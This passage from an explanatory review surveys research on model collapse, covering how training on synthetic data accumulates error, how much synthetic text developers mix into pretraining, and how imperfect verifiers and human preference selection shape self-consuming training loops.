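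The two sides mostly disagree about what "collapse" means. In the regression theorem, the error under accumulation rises with every fit, which meets Alemohammad and colleagues' definition of a MAD process as one whose expected distance from the real data grows over the generations. But the error never exceeds 1.64 times the first error, which is what Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean by avoiding collapse.

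Their one factual disagreement is about whether the degradation continues. If it is inevitable but delayed, the curve should eventually start rising again. The face experiment can't settle this, because its graph covers only about six generations, with very few points after the fifth. A second experiment in the 2024 version, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not discuss, gives some support to the view that degradation is inevitable. Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive diffusion models on 60,000 images of handwritten digits plus the output of all earlier models. When they favoured typical outputs, the distance from the real digits kept rising over about ten generations, though more slowly than when they added only the newest model's output. The calculation with a fixed shift predicts this, because choosing typical examples pushes every generation in the same direction.

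Developers need to know how much damage accumulation does after a realistic number of generations. It did not measurably worsen test loss in the language experiments, but in the face experiment it doubled the distance from real images, which few developers would accept.

### Later models have no reason to be better

The accumulation results show that a model trained partly on its own output does not have to keep getting worse. They are much weaker evidence that such a model would improve. In the regression theorem, the first model is the best, and every later model is a little worse on average. The tenth trains on ten times as much data as the first and has 55% more error. A developer who cared only about accuracy would keep the first model and discard the synthetic data.

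Test error also measures distance from the original source, so a perfect copy of that source would get the best possible score. A model that wrote better stories than those in TinyStories would get a higher test loss if its stories differed from them. These experiments therefore could not have detected that kind of improvement, and no step in the loops selected for it, as was also true when new data replaced the old.

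Some later models came closer to the source than the first one did. This happened with the TinyStories models, and also when Kazdan and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to scattered points by placing a small bump on each point and adding the bumps together. Synthetic points filled the gaps between the real ones and brought the curve closer to the true distribution. When the same team fine-tuned a Gemma model on mixtures of real and synthetic examples, adding about 1,000 synthetic examples lowered the loss if there were no more than 1,024 real ones. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised the loss. Where synthetic data helped, it probably did so by letting the model learn more from the real data it already had. This kind of gain ends once the model has learned what it can from those data.

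*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes the same limit for image generators. In loops that use measures such as accumulation to contain the damage, performance levels off at or below that of the first model. The paper proposes a training method, SIMS, that is meant to prevent the degradation completely while the real data stay fixed. According to its review of earlier work, fresh real data or a verifier that selects the synthetic examples had completely prevented degradation, but no previous method had done so in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

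Outside information changed the result in Alemohammad and colleagues' fresh data loop. In one version, each model learned a 100-dimensional bell curve from 100 new real samples and 900 samples from its predecessor. The error settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. In related simulations, a moderate amount of synthetic data improved a model's accuracy as extra real samples would have, because its predecessor's output carried information about real samples from earlier generations. When the researchers favoured typical outputs, less synthetic data could be added before the models did worse than they would have on the new real samples alone.

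## Mixing synthetic text into pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. Developers pretrain on a mix of old human text, newly collected human text and synthetic text, a setup roughly like Alemohammad and colleagues' fresh data loop. Developers need to know how much synthetic text they can include before it does harm. Theoretical answers range from almost none to almost all, depending mainly on whether the errors in the synthetic text shrink over time.

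### An error that more data does not remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) give the most pessimistic answer in *Strong Model Collapse*. They argue that if even 1% of a training set is synthetic, adding more data in the same proportions can eventually stop helping. Their main analysis covers a single round of training, not degradation across generations. They use "collapse" in the last sense Schaeffer and colleagues listed, where test loss stops falling with more data the way it would with real data.

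Their basic model is again linear regression, with *d* inputs and noise of variance σ². Real examples follow the true weights, *w*\*, and synthetic examples follow slightly wrong ones, *w*\* + δ. The quantity *c*² measures how wrong they are. It is the average squared gap between the outputs that the two sets of weights predict. If a share *p* of the *n* training examples is synthetic and *n* is much larger than *d*, the expected test error is about

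σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term is sampling noise, which falls as the dataset grows. The second remains because the regression fits a single rule to examples that follow two different ones. With plenty of data, the fitted rule approaches the average of the two, weighted by the number of examples that follow each, which is *w*\* + *p*δ. More data in the same proportions only makes the estimate of this wrong average more precise.

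Any fixed share of synthetic data therefore does harm eventually, but small shares do little harm because the share is squared. The table assumes that σ² and *c*² are both 1, so the synthetic rule's error is as large as the noise.

| Synthetic share | Error left with unlimited data | Examples per input before noise falls to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 11 |

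The middle row describes a developer who uses unfiltered web pages with the 10% AI share that Bestvater and colleagues found in July 2026. But nobody knows the right value of *c*² for text. If it were 0.01 instead of 1, the remaining error would be a hundred times smaller.

One remedy is to give the synthetic examples less weight, which requires knowing which examples are synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the best weight for them approaches zero as the dataset grows, so the developer might as well discard them.

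Larger models are not reliably less affected by synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues varied the size of a simplified neural network and found that an intermediate size did best when the synthetic data were poor. A small model can represent only part of the true pattern or the flawed one in the synthetic data, so it learns less of the error than a larger model does. Their theory predicts that this reverses once parameters outnumber training examples. Beyond that point, extra size can reduce the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

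The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on a collection of children's stories similar to TinyStories, mixed with stories generated by a 124-million-parameter model trained on the same collection. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the fall in test loss, and they predicted that the loss would eventually level off, or nearly so. When they trained on synthetic stories alone, deeper models did better up to about 10 billion tokens and shallower ones did better beyond about 30 billion. This fits the theory, but the shallower models also overfitted less, which could explain the result on its own.

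### Synthetic data from models that keep improving

In Dohmatob and colleagues' regression, the synthetic examples are just as wrong whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a trillion. That may be true of text from one old model, but a company's newer models usually make fewer mistakes than its older ones.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a loop in which the source of the synthetic data can improve. In each round, a batch of new real data and a batch of output from the newest model join all the earlier data, and the next model trains on the whole pool. They prove that the models converge on the real distribution, under fairly mild conditions on the type of model. Suppose that with *n* real examples alone, a model's error would shrink in proportion to 1/*n*ʳ, and that a share α of each round's new data is real.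 The error after *t* rounds then shrinks at least as fast as

1/tˢ, where s is the smaller of r and α

(When *r* and α are equal, there is an additional logarithmic factor.)

The bell-curve loop shows where the two rates come from. In round *t*, the new data make up about 1/*t* of the pool. The synthetic part is centred on the current model's estimate, so only the real part moves the estimate towards the true centre. Each round therefore moves the estimate α/*t* of the way to the truth, and over many rounds an early error shrinks in proportion to 1/tᵅ. The sampling noise fades as 1/√t, as in ordinary statistics. In the long run, whichever fades more slowly determines the error.

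If more than half of the new data is real, halving the error in this loop takes four times as many rounds, the same as with real data alone. It takes 16 times as many when the real share is 25%, about 1,000 times as many when it is 10%, and about 10³⁰ times as many when it is 1%. The models still converge at 1%, but doing so would take longer than a human lifetime.

Wang and colleagues also show that the models converge on the distribution the real data come from. If that source is biased and stays biased, the models end up with the same bias. A developer can correct the bias by collecting better real data in later rounds, but can't detect it from the synthetic data.

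*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reaches an even more favourable result for accumulated data. It reports that, under standard statistical assumptions, the share of real data can shrink towards zero without causing collapse, as long as each round's sample is large enough. The required sample size grows very slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions, where a method that would find the truth from real data alone collapses arbitrarily fast once synthetic data are added.

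### One real data point per round

King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (May 2026) that as little as one data point from the outside world could prevent model collapse "in all cases", citing a study published in *Physical Review Letters*. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), an earlier preprint of the study, says more cautiously that outside data may prevent collapse, depending on the model and the data.

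Their loop uses replacement. In each round, the current model generates *M* examples, *m* outside examples are added, and the next model trains only on this combined set. "One data point" therefore means one per round. The models belong to the exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin flip. Without outside data, such a loop permanently loses most or all of its variety, as the copying loop does. One outside example per round can prevent this, however large *M* is, because it keeps reintroducing what the model has lost.

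This is a weak form of success, because the model escapes the dead end but may still be very inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula that can be applied to a model that has only to estimate a fair coin's chance of heads. With one real flip per round, the estimate keeps drifting, and in the long run it is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. With *m* real flips per round, the model is about as accurate as an estimate from 2*m* + 1 real flips, no matter how many flips it generates itself. So 100 real flips per round are worth about 201 flips in total, which gives a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. Far more than 201 real flips enter the loop over time, but the noise from repeated resampling erases most of what they contributed.

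Jangjoo and colleagues also find that a prior (a built-in preference for some parameter values) can prevent collapse without outside data. The model then drifts towards its designers' assumptions. King's College London reports that the team saw a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

### Which assumptions make the difference

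These results are compatible because they describe different loops.

| | Source of synthetic data | Earlier data | Real data | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A source with a constant error | None, since there is one round | A fixed share of an ever larger dataset | Stops falling at p²c² |
| Wang and colleagues | The newest model | Kept | A fixed share of each round's new data | Falls to zero, but slowly if the real share is small |
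| Jangjoo and colleagues | The newest model | Discarded | A few examples per round | Keeps fluctuating, less so with more real examples |

The crux between Dohmatob and colleagues and Wang and colleagues is whether synthetic data become more accurate as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues assume that each model's output is a fair sample of what it has learned. Suppose instead that every model adds the same fixed shift, *b*, as in the earlier example. In the bell-curve loop, the real data then pull the centre back by α/*t* of its error in each round, while the synthetic data push it away by (1 − α)*b*/*t*. The two balance when the error is

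b(1 − α)/α

If half of the new data is real, the final error is *b*, and if a tenth is real, it is 9*b*. More data in the same proportions will not lower the error. Dohmatob and colleagues describe this kind of plateau. It is still better than accumulation with no new real data, where the same shifts add up without limit. Language models have systematic biases, so their error seems more likely to plateau than to converge to zero, but the height of the plateau cannot be predicted from theory.

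### A thousand models trained on measured mixtures

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of mixing in synthetic text by training more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. The human text was unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, produced three kinds of synthetic text from samples of the same pages. It rewrote some pages in clear, well-structured English like that of Wikipedia, recast others as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters using only topics or outlines from the pages.

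In the main experiments, synthetic text made up none, a third, two-thirds or all of the training data. The researchers trained about 400 other models to find the best share, trying ten values between 0% and 100%. They measured test loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 other types of English text.

| Synthetic text | Result when used alone | Best share when mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in clear English | No real advantage over web text | About 30% at all scales tested |
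| Pages recast as questions and answers | No real advantage over web text | About 50% in small runs, falling to about 30% |
| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | Often under 5% in small runs, more in large ones |

With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached a given test loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Mixtures also did better than any synthetic text used on its own.

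Dohmatob and colleagues' formula predicts that the harm from a fixed synthetic share becomes visible only as the dataset grows, because sampling noise hides it while data are scarce. Kang and colleagues' results for textbooks show the opposite timing. Training on textbook text often raised the loss, especially in small runs, and a mixture with one-third textbooks started out worse than web text alone but overtook it after about 20 billion tokens. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text, so too much of this material is clearly harmful. Kang and colleagues interpret the higher losses as largely consistent with predictions of model collapse, but the shape of the curves does not match strong model collapse.

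The researchers also fitted the formula *E* + *B*/*D*ᵝ to their results, where *D* is the number of tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. In a related fit that also accounted for model size, they estimated this remaining loss for each mixture. It was lower for every mixture that included synthetic text than for web text alone, whereas it should be higher under Dohmatob and colleagues' theory. These estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the experiments.

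Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as real data. In the regression, real examples follow exactly the rule that the test measures. Kang and colleagues tested their models on a range of texts, mostly better edited than raw web pages, so web text is also an imperfect guide to the test text. If web text misses the target by an error δ₁ and synthetic text by δ₂, a mixture misses it by the weighted average of the two. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so a mixture can do better than either source alone. Vocabulary alone can't explain the mixture's advantage, because Kang and colleagues found that word frequencies in the web text were closer to those in the test text than word frequencies in any synthetic set were.

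Rewritten pages also take their content from pages written by people, which the textbooks mostly do not. The rewriting model was larger than any of the models being trained, so some of the benefit could be distillation. But when Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models of three sizes as rewriters, the one with 8 billion parameters produced better training data than the one with 3 billion, and the one with 70 billion gave no further improvement. For pages in clear English, the 70-billion model's versions were consistently worse than the 8-billion model's. If the gain came mainly from the rewriter's knowledge, the largest rewriter should have helped most, so cleaner presentation of the human text probably accounts for much of the gain.

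These results may not apply to frontier models, for two reasons. A high synthetic share worked slightly less well for larger students than for smaller ones, and the largest had only 3 billion parameters. Also, none of the students generated training data for a successor, so the experiment covers only one round of training on text from a model that people trained separately.

### What developers put in their training sets

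Several developers now document synthetic pretraining data in their technical reports. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. In its announcement of the model, the company uses AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's phrase "fossil fuel" to describe human data, which it says is finite and growing far more slowly than computing power.

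Moonshot responded by rephrasing part of its human text. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that the team rewrote factual material in different styles and from different perspectives, up to twice. They rewrote long documents one segment at a time, giving the rewriting model the previous rewritten segment for reference. The training data then contains the same fact in several wordings instead of repeating the same sentence. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy was 23.8% after repeated passes over the original text and 28.9% with ten rephrasings. The rephrasing added no new facts, so the gain came from learning the existing ones better.

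*KORMo* (2025) describes an open Korean and English model pretrained on about 3,462 billion tokens. These include 1,000 billion tokens that a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote from high-quality web pages, and 25 billion from Cosmopedia, another synthetic collection. These two synthetic sources make up about 30% of the total, which happens to be close to the best share in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

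Developers have continued to mix synthetic text into pretraining in 2026. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 8.2 trillion tokens of data, including web text, code, books and synthetic data. The developers generated the new synthetic data with stronger open models as well as their own, and greatly increased the proportion of software engineering data and of examples in which a model uses tools. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the model's roughly 12.5 trillion training tokens came from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. That figure doesn't measure how much of the data was synthetic, because the Nemotron datasets also contain ordinary web text. The 1 trillion synthetic tokens in KORMo's training data also came from a Nemotron collection. When many developers use the same few collections, patterns from the models that generated the synthetic text can spread widely, even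 if no company trains on its own output.

Unlike in the replacement loops, the developers of these training sets keep the human text, often start from a human document when they generate a new one, and generate text with models other than the one they are training. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told Communications of the ACM (2025) that model collapse matters but is not the imminent disaster that some news coverage described. He advised companies to track how people use their models so they can avoid training on their own synthetic data. The technical reports come mostly from developers who publish their models, though, and the largest American companies may do things differently.

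### The objection that model outputs are too alike

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, gave a reason to doubt that this approach can go much further. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed why a language model can't simply read a book, write down its thoughts about it and learn from those. Each such text might look excellent, he said, but "all of the samples you get from models are silently collapsed", meaning that they cover only a tiny part of the range of possible thoughts. ChatGPT, for example, could tell only about three jokes. He said that if a model reflects on the same chapter ten times, its answers will be much the same, and that a model that keeps training on too much of its own output will get worse.

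Karpathy claims that a finished model's output already lacks variety before any loop begins. This differs from sampling error, which removes variety over many generations. If he is right, a bigger sample doesn't help, because a model that produces only three jokes will repeat those three even in a million samples. A developer who inspects individual examples for quality wouldn't notice the problem either, because each example is fine on its own.

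Rephrasing partly avoids this problem because the variety comes from the source documents. A million different web pages give a million different rewritten pages, even if the model writes them all in the same style. The textbook chapters drew on less source material, which may be one reason they made poorer training data. But each further version of the same page adds less, which fits Karpathy's point, since he wants a model to produce new thought about the material.

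Karpathy offered no measurements, and he was less sure about how deep the problem goes. He first said there is "possibly no fundamental solution", but when Patel asked him later, he said he didn't know whether the problem was "super fundamental". He thought developers could probably train models to give more varied answers, although the models might then drift into rare words or a language of their own. He believed companies hadn't tried very hard because most uses of their models don't require variety. That makes the lack of variety partly a side effect of commercial choices, which companies could revise if they needed better synthetic data.

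### Rising benchmark scores and lost tails

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and language models' highest scores on that index kept rising through September 2026. By then, developers had been collecting web pages written after ChatGPT's release for several years and adding synthetic text on purpose. The rising scores are hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 2, in which any training on model output soon makes models worse overall.

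The index is much less informative about smaller effects. Over the same period, companies used more computing power and better training methods, which could have hidden some damage from synthetic text. They also choose which models to release, so a training run that went badly may never get a score. Nobody knows how high the scores would have been if the same amount of fresh human text had replaced the synthetic text.

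An average over benchmarks also cannot rule out that the tails of the distribution are disappearing. Kang and colleagues found that words which were common in their test text but rare or absent in a training set, such as the Danish *hvor*, caused high losses, and that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages. Those words hardly affect the average loss, and the mixtures with rewritten pages still had a lower test loss. A model could likewise forget obscure facts or repeat the same few jokes while its score on mathematics and programming problems improved. To detect this, researchers would have to give successive models the same prompts many times and count the distinct answers, or track their loss on text chosen for its rarity.

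## Filtering synthetic data with an imperfect verifier

Fresh human text can bring outside information into a training loop, and so can a verifier outside the model that checks its output. In each round, the model generates candidate examples, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer trains the next model on the accepted examples. In Guo and colleagues' replacement loop, rejecting the worst 30% of passages preserved sentence structure that random removal did not. How much such a loop can improve the model depends on which errors the verifier makes.

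### What a yes-or-no verdict adds

The earlier model writes valid proofs 30% of the time. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones (these rates are invented). Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 270 of the 300 valid ones and 70 of the 700 invalid ones, so 79% of the next model's training data is valid. The model wrote all of these proofs, but the verifier's selection adds information about which ones are valid, which the model's text alone did not contain. A verifier that accepted valid and invalid proofs at the same rate would leave the valid share at 30%, however many proofs it rejected.

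More generally, if a verifier accepts correct examples with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong examples by φ/ψ, which is nine here. If the verifier makes its mistakes at random, a second round would multiply the ratio by nine again and raise the valid share to 97%. But if the verifier is a fixed program that always accepts the same 70 invalid proofs, and the next model only copies its training data, the second round removes no invalid proofs and the valid share stays at 79%.

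### How many mistakes a verifier can make

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a verifier must be for a simple task, sorting points into two classes. A flawed generator labels the points and gets a share *p* of them wrong. The verifier filters the labels, and a new classifier trains on the accepted ones. With unlimited data, the new classifier learns the right rule if correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering, which means that (1 − p)φ must be greater than pψ. This rearranges to

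p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. It is 1/2 without filtering and 2/3 for a verifier that accepts wrong labels half as often as correct ones. For a perfect verifier it is 1, so training works even if the generator is nearly always wrong. If the generator's error rate is below the breakdown point, the new classifier matches the best possible one, and if it is above, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the right rule. The switch is this sharp only with unlimited data. In simulations with limited data and a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more.

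The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (five numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). After training on 200,000 solved examples, it came within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate it assigned the highest probability was accurate in only 19.2% of cases, so the model often failed to identify correct answers it had produced.

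Feng and colleagues next trained new transformers from scratch on the first transformer's answers. Without filtering, the new model did worse than the first, even when it trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the first had. When a verifier accepted only correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled. They also built noisy verifiers that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the first once the breakdown point reached about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting about 54% of wrong answers. By that calculation, about two-thirds of the accepted answers were still wrong.

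Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, where their theory puts the threshold. But a model with 20.2% accuracy has an error rate of about 80%, so the verifier could be considerably worse than the theory requires. This is likely because a two-class problem has only one wrong label, so the errors all push in the same direction, whereas wrong eigenvalues differ from each other and their errors can partly cancel.

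In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with the professional one. A model trained on the best-scoring eighth of the synthetic summaries did better than a model trained on all the professional summaries. This is less surprising given that the scoring used the professional summaries of all 307,000 articles, so the selection added human information that the first model had not been trained on.

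The result was very different when a fine-tuned Llama-3 model selected the summaries. It wrote better summaries than the generator, but its selection was about as useful as random selection. The generator's own selection worked better, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the new articles it had to work with. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger model is a better verifier. The breakdown point predicted the verifiers' ranking well, and a developer can estimate it before training, but only with examples whose correct answers are known.

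### Less variance in exchange for bias

Feng and colleagues' theory describes a verifier by how often it errs. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, also model the direction of its errors. Their setting is again linear regression, with inputs *x*, an output *y*, true weights *w*\* and noise variance σ². The verifier has its own weights, *v*, and accepts a synthetic example if

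|y − x·v| ≤ r|x| + s

where |x| is the length of the input vector and *s* is a fixed allowance for noise. The distance between *v* and *w*\* is the verifier's bias, and *r* sets its strictness, with a smaller *r* rejecting more examples. The developer sees only the verdicts and never learns *v* itself.

The effect is easiest to see when the model has to estimate a single number. The first estimate is the average of *n* real measurements, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. The model generates synthetic measurements scattered around this estimate, the verifier accepts those inside a window, and the average of the accepted ones becomes the new estimate. Suppose the window is centred on the true value and the first estimate was too low. The window then cuts off more low measurements than high ones, so the average of the rest moves up. If the first estimate was too high, the average moves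 down. Either way, filtering reduces the random error that came from having limited real data.

Yi and colleagues derive a formula for the new error. If the window extends one σ to either side of the truth and synthetic data are plentiful, a chance error shrinks to about 29% of its size, which cuts the expected squared error by more than 90%. But if the centre of the window is off by an amount *b*, the new estimate is off by about 0.71*b* on average. With 100 real measurements, the formula gives these values:

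| Verifier's error | Model's squared error before filtering | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100σ² | 0.0008σ² |
| 0.1σ | 0.0100σ² | 0.0059σ² |
| 0.2σ | 0.0100σ² | 0.0210σ² |

With this window, filtering helps as long as the verifier's error is less than about 1.35 times the model's typical error, σ/√n. A looser verifier can have a larger error without doing harm, but it also improves the model less. For a very strict verifier, the limit falls to 1 times the model's typical error, so the verifier must be at least as accurate as the model it checks.

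The same verifier can therefore help one model and harm another. A verifier error of 0.1σ is acceptable when the model has learned from 100 real measurements. After 10,000 measurements, the model's typical error is only 0.01σ, and filtering with that verifier would make its squared error about 50 times larger.

### Repeated rounds lead to the verifier's estimate

Yi and colleagues' main theorem covers a developer who repeats the loop, training each new model only on accepted synthetic data. In each round, the distance between the model's weights and the verifier's weights, *v*, shrinks by at least a fixed factor, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise fades and the model converges on *v*. It reaches *w*\* only if the verifier has no bias. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges but not which weights it converges on. Without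 a verifier, nothing moves the model toward *v*, so larger samples can keep the error from growing but cannot reduce it.

In a hypothetical example, the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9.5, and each round closes half the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's.

| Round | Model starting at 8 | Model starting at 9.8 | Model starting at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 9.80 | 11.00 |
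| 1 | 8.75 | 9.65 | 10.25 |
| 2 | 9.13 | 9.58 | 9.88 |
| 3 | 9.31 | 9.54 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The model that starts at 8 improves in every round, and its error falls from 2 to 0.5. The model that starts at 9.8 is initially more accurate than the verifier, and its error grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The model that starts at 11 passes the true value on its way to the verifier's estimate, so its error falls to about 0.1 by the second round and then rises to 0.5. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see only improvement.

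The theorem holds only if the verifier rejects errors in both directions. In the single-number version, Yi and colleagues also consider a verifier that rejects values above some limit but accepts anything below it. The estimate then drifts downward without limit. By the same logic, a filter that rejected answers that were too short but never ones that were too long could make a language model's answers longer in every round.

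### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on an image autoencoder, the type of model that generated the faces in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment. They first trained it on only 500 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset. The verifier was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the classifier rated most realistic and retrained the autoencoder on them.

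Without filtering, the images degraded severely. When the verifier was a classifier trained on all 60,000 real digits, the distance between generated and real images fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. An autoencoder trained directly on those digits reached a distance of 17.56. The loop's autoencoder therefore gained much of the benefit of real images it never saw, using only the verifier's filtering. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits gave smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the images stopped improving early or got worse.

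A developer who had the 60,000 digits would do better to train on them directly. When the researchers started the loop with an autoencoder already trained on all of them, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement. The theory predicts this, because the verifier had no information that the model lacked.

In additional runs of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues also tracked a form of test loss. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then deteriorated, as in the last column of the invented example, even though the digits became sharper. It ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the autoencoder trained on all the real digits. Yi and colleagues point out that the verifier judged realism and had no means of preserving variety, so it disproportionately rejected forms of digits that were hard for the model to generate.

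They also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of XSUM, another dataset of news articles and summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. The model's score on new articles rose during the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value. The unfiltered model may have avoided decay because every round used real articles. The information again came from people, since the verifier compared the model's summaries with human ones.

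A filter can also be much simpler than these. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, trained a classifier on the first model's internal representations of real images and discarded images that it classified with low confidence. This reduced the damage over the generations without human labelling, because the first set of real images served as the standard of comparison.

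### A verifier needs varied candidates

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, October 2026) analyses regression with an unbiased verifier, which accepts an answer if it lies within a distance δ of the true value. Sheen and Zhou draw the synthetic inputs at random and vary both δ and the amount of noise that the model adds to its answers, whereas Yi and colleagues chose the inputs along fixed directions and kept the noise constant.

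They find that some noise is useful. Suppose a model's answer to a question is always too low by the same amount. Without noise, every answer is equally wrong, and the verifier either accepts them all or rejects them all. With noise, some answers are higher by chance. The verifier accepts more of those, so the average accepted answer is closer to the truth. When enough examples survive the filter and the developer updates all the weights, the part of the squared error that comes from the first model shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the ratio of δ to the size of the noise. If the noise is very small, even a strict verifier helps little, because it mostly accepts answers to questions that the model could already answer. Too much noise also does harm, because it makes the retrained model's estimates less precise.

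Karpathy's complaint that a model's samples are too alike therefore also applies to filtered loops. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the verifier can reject it but has no better one to accept. Raising the temperature can help if some of the new answers it produces are better.

Stricter filtering can also increase prediction error when developers fine-tune only some of a model's weights, as they often do to save computing power. The remaining weights keep their errors, which add noise to the weights being updated, and a strict verifier leaves fewer examples to average out that noise. As the verifier becomes stricter, the prediction error can therefore fall at first and then rise. When developers update all the weights over repeated rounds, the initial error's contribution shrinks by a constant factor per round if δ is small enough compared with the noise.

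### Selecting what people prefer

People who use image generators often act as verifiers without intending to. Midjourney, for example, offers four images per request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of such picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each model trains on users' favourite images from the previous model.

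They assume that every image *x* has a reward, r(x), which measures how much people like it, and that a user who sees *K* images picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If *K* is very large, each round of selection and retraining multiplies the probability of each image by e^r(x) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Small differences in reward therefore compound over rounds. If two kinds of image are equally common at first and their rewards differ by 0.1 (again an invented number), the preferred kind is about 148 times as common as the other after 50 rounds.

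Ferbach and colleagues prove that in each round the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / M

where Var(e^r) is its variance among the model's current images and *M* is the highest value that the first model's images can reach. Selection works by replacing less popular images with more popular ones, so the gain depends on how much they differ. As the average approaches *M*, the variance disappears. In the end, the model produces only the images with the highest reward, in the same proportions to each other as in the first model's output. If a single image has the highest reward, only that image survives.

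The first model therefore sets a second limit in this theory. Selection can make that model's best outputs more common but can't create an output the model would never have produced. Real models generalise from their training data, so they may get past this limit, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the loss of variety with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 using simulated choices. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the category. The categories' shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories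 than others.

Keeping real photographs in the training data prevented most of this. When they made up two-thirds of the data, the ten categories stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The real data also limited how much the reward rose.

### Raising the verifier's ceiling

Filtering can make a model improve in a loop that would otherwise degrade it, but a fixed, biased verifier eventually stops or reverses the improvement. A defender of self-improvement can reply that developers could raise the limit on improvement by improving the verifier along with the model. In the invented example, improving the verifier's estimate from 9.5 to 9.9 would bring the model up to 9.9.

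Improving the verifier means moving its estimate closer to the truth. Making it stricter only makes the model converge to the same estimate sooner. Retraining it on examples it has already accepted doesn't help, because once the loop has converged, those examples are centred on the verifier's own estimate. Improving it requires information about the truth that is independent of both the model and the verifier, such as new measurements or careful human judgements. In simple regression, halving a verifier's typical error takes about four times as many real examples, so each further halving requires more data than the last.

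A verifier that changes under the model's influence can make matters worse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' analysis to users whose tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. If the model trains only on the users' picks, an output takes over completely when it is common enough at the start and close enough to what the users already like. Their preferences then shift to match it fully, so which output takes over depends on the starting point. If every round includes a large enough share of fixed reference data, the model and the preferences settle into the same state wherever they started. That state depends on the reference data, so whoever chooses those data has a large influence on the outcome.

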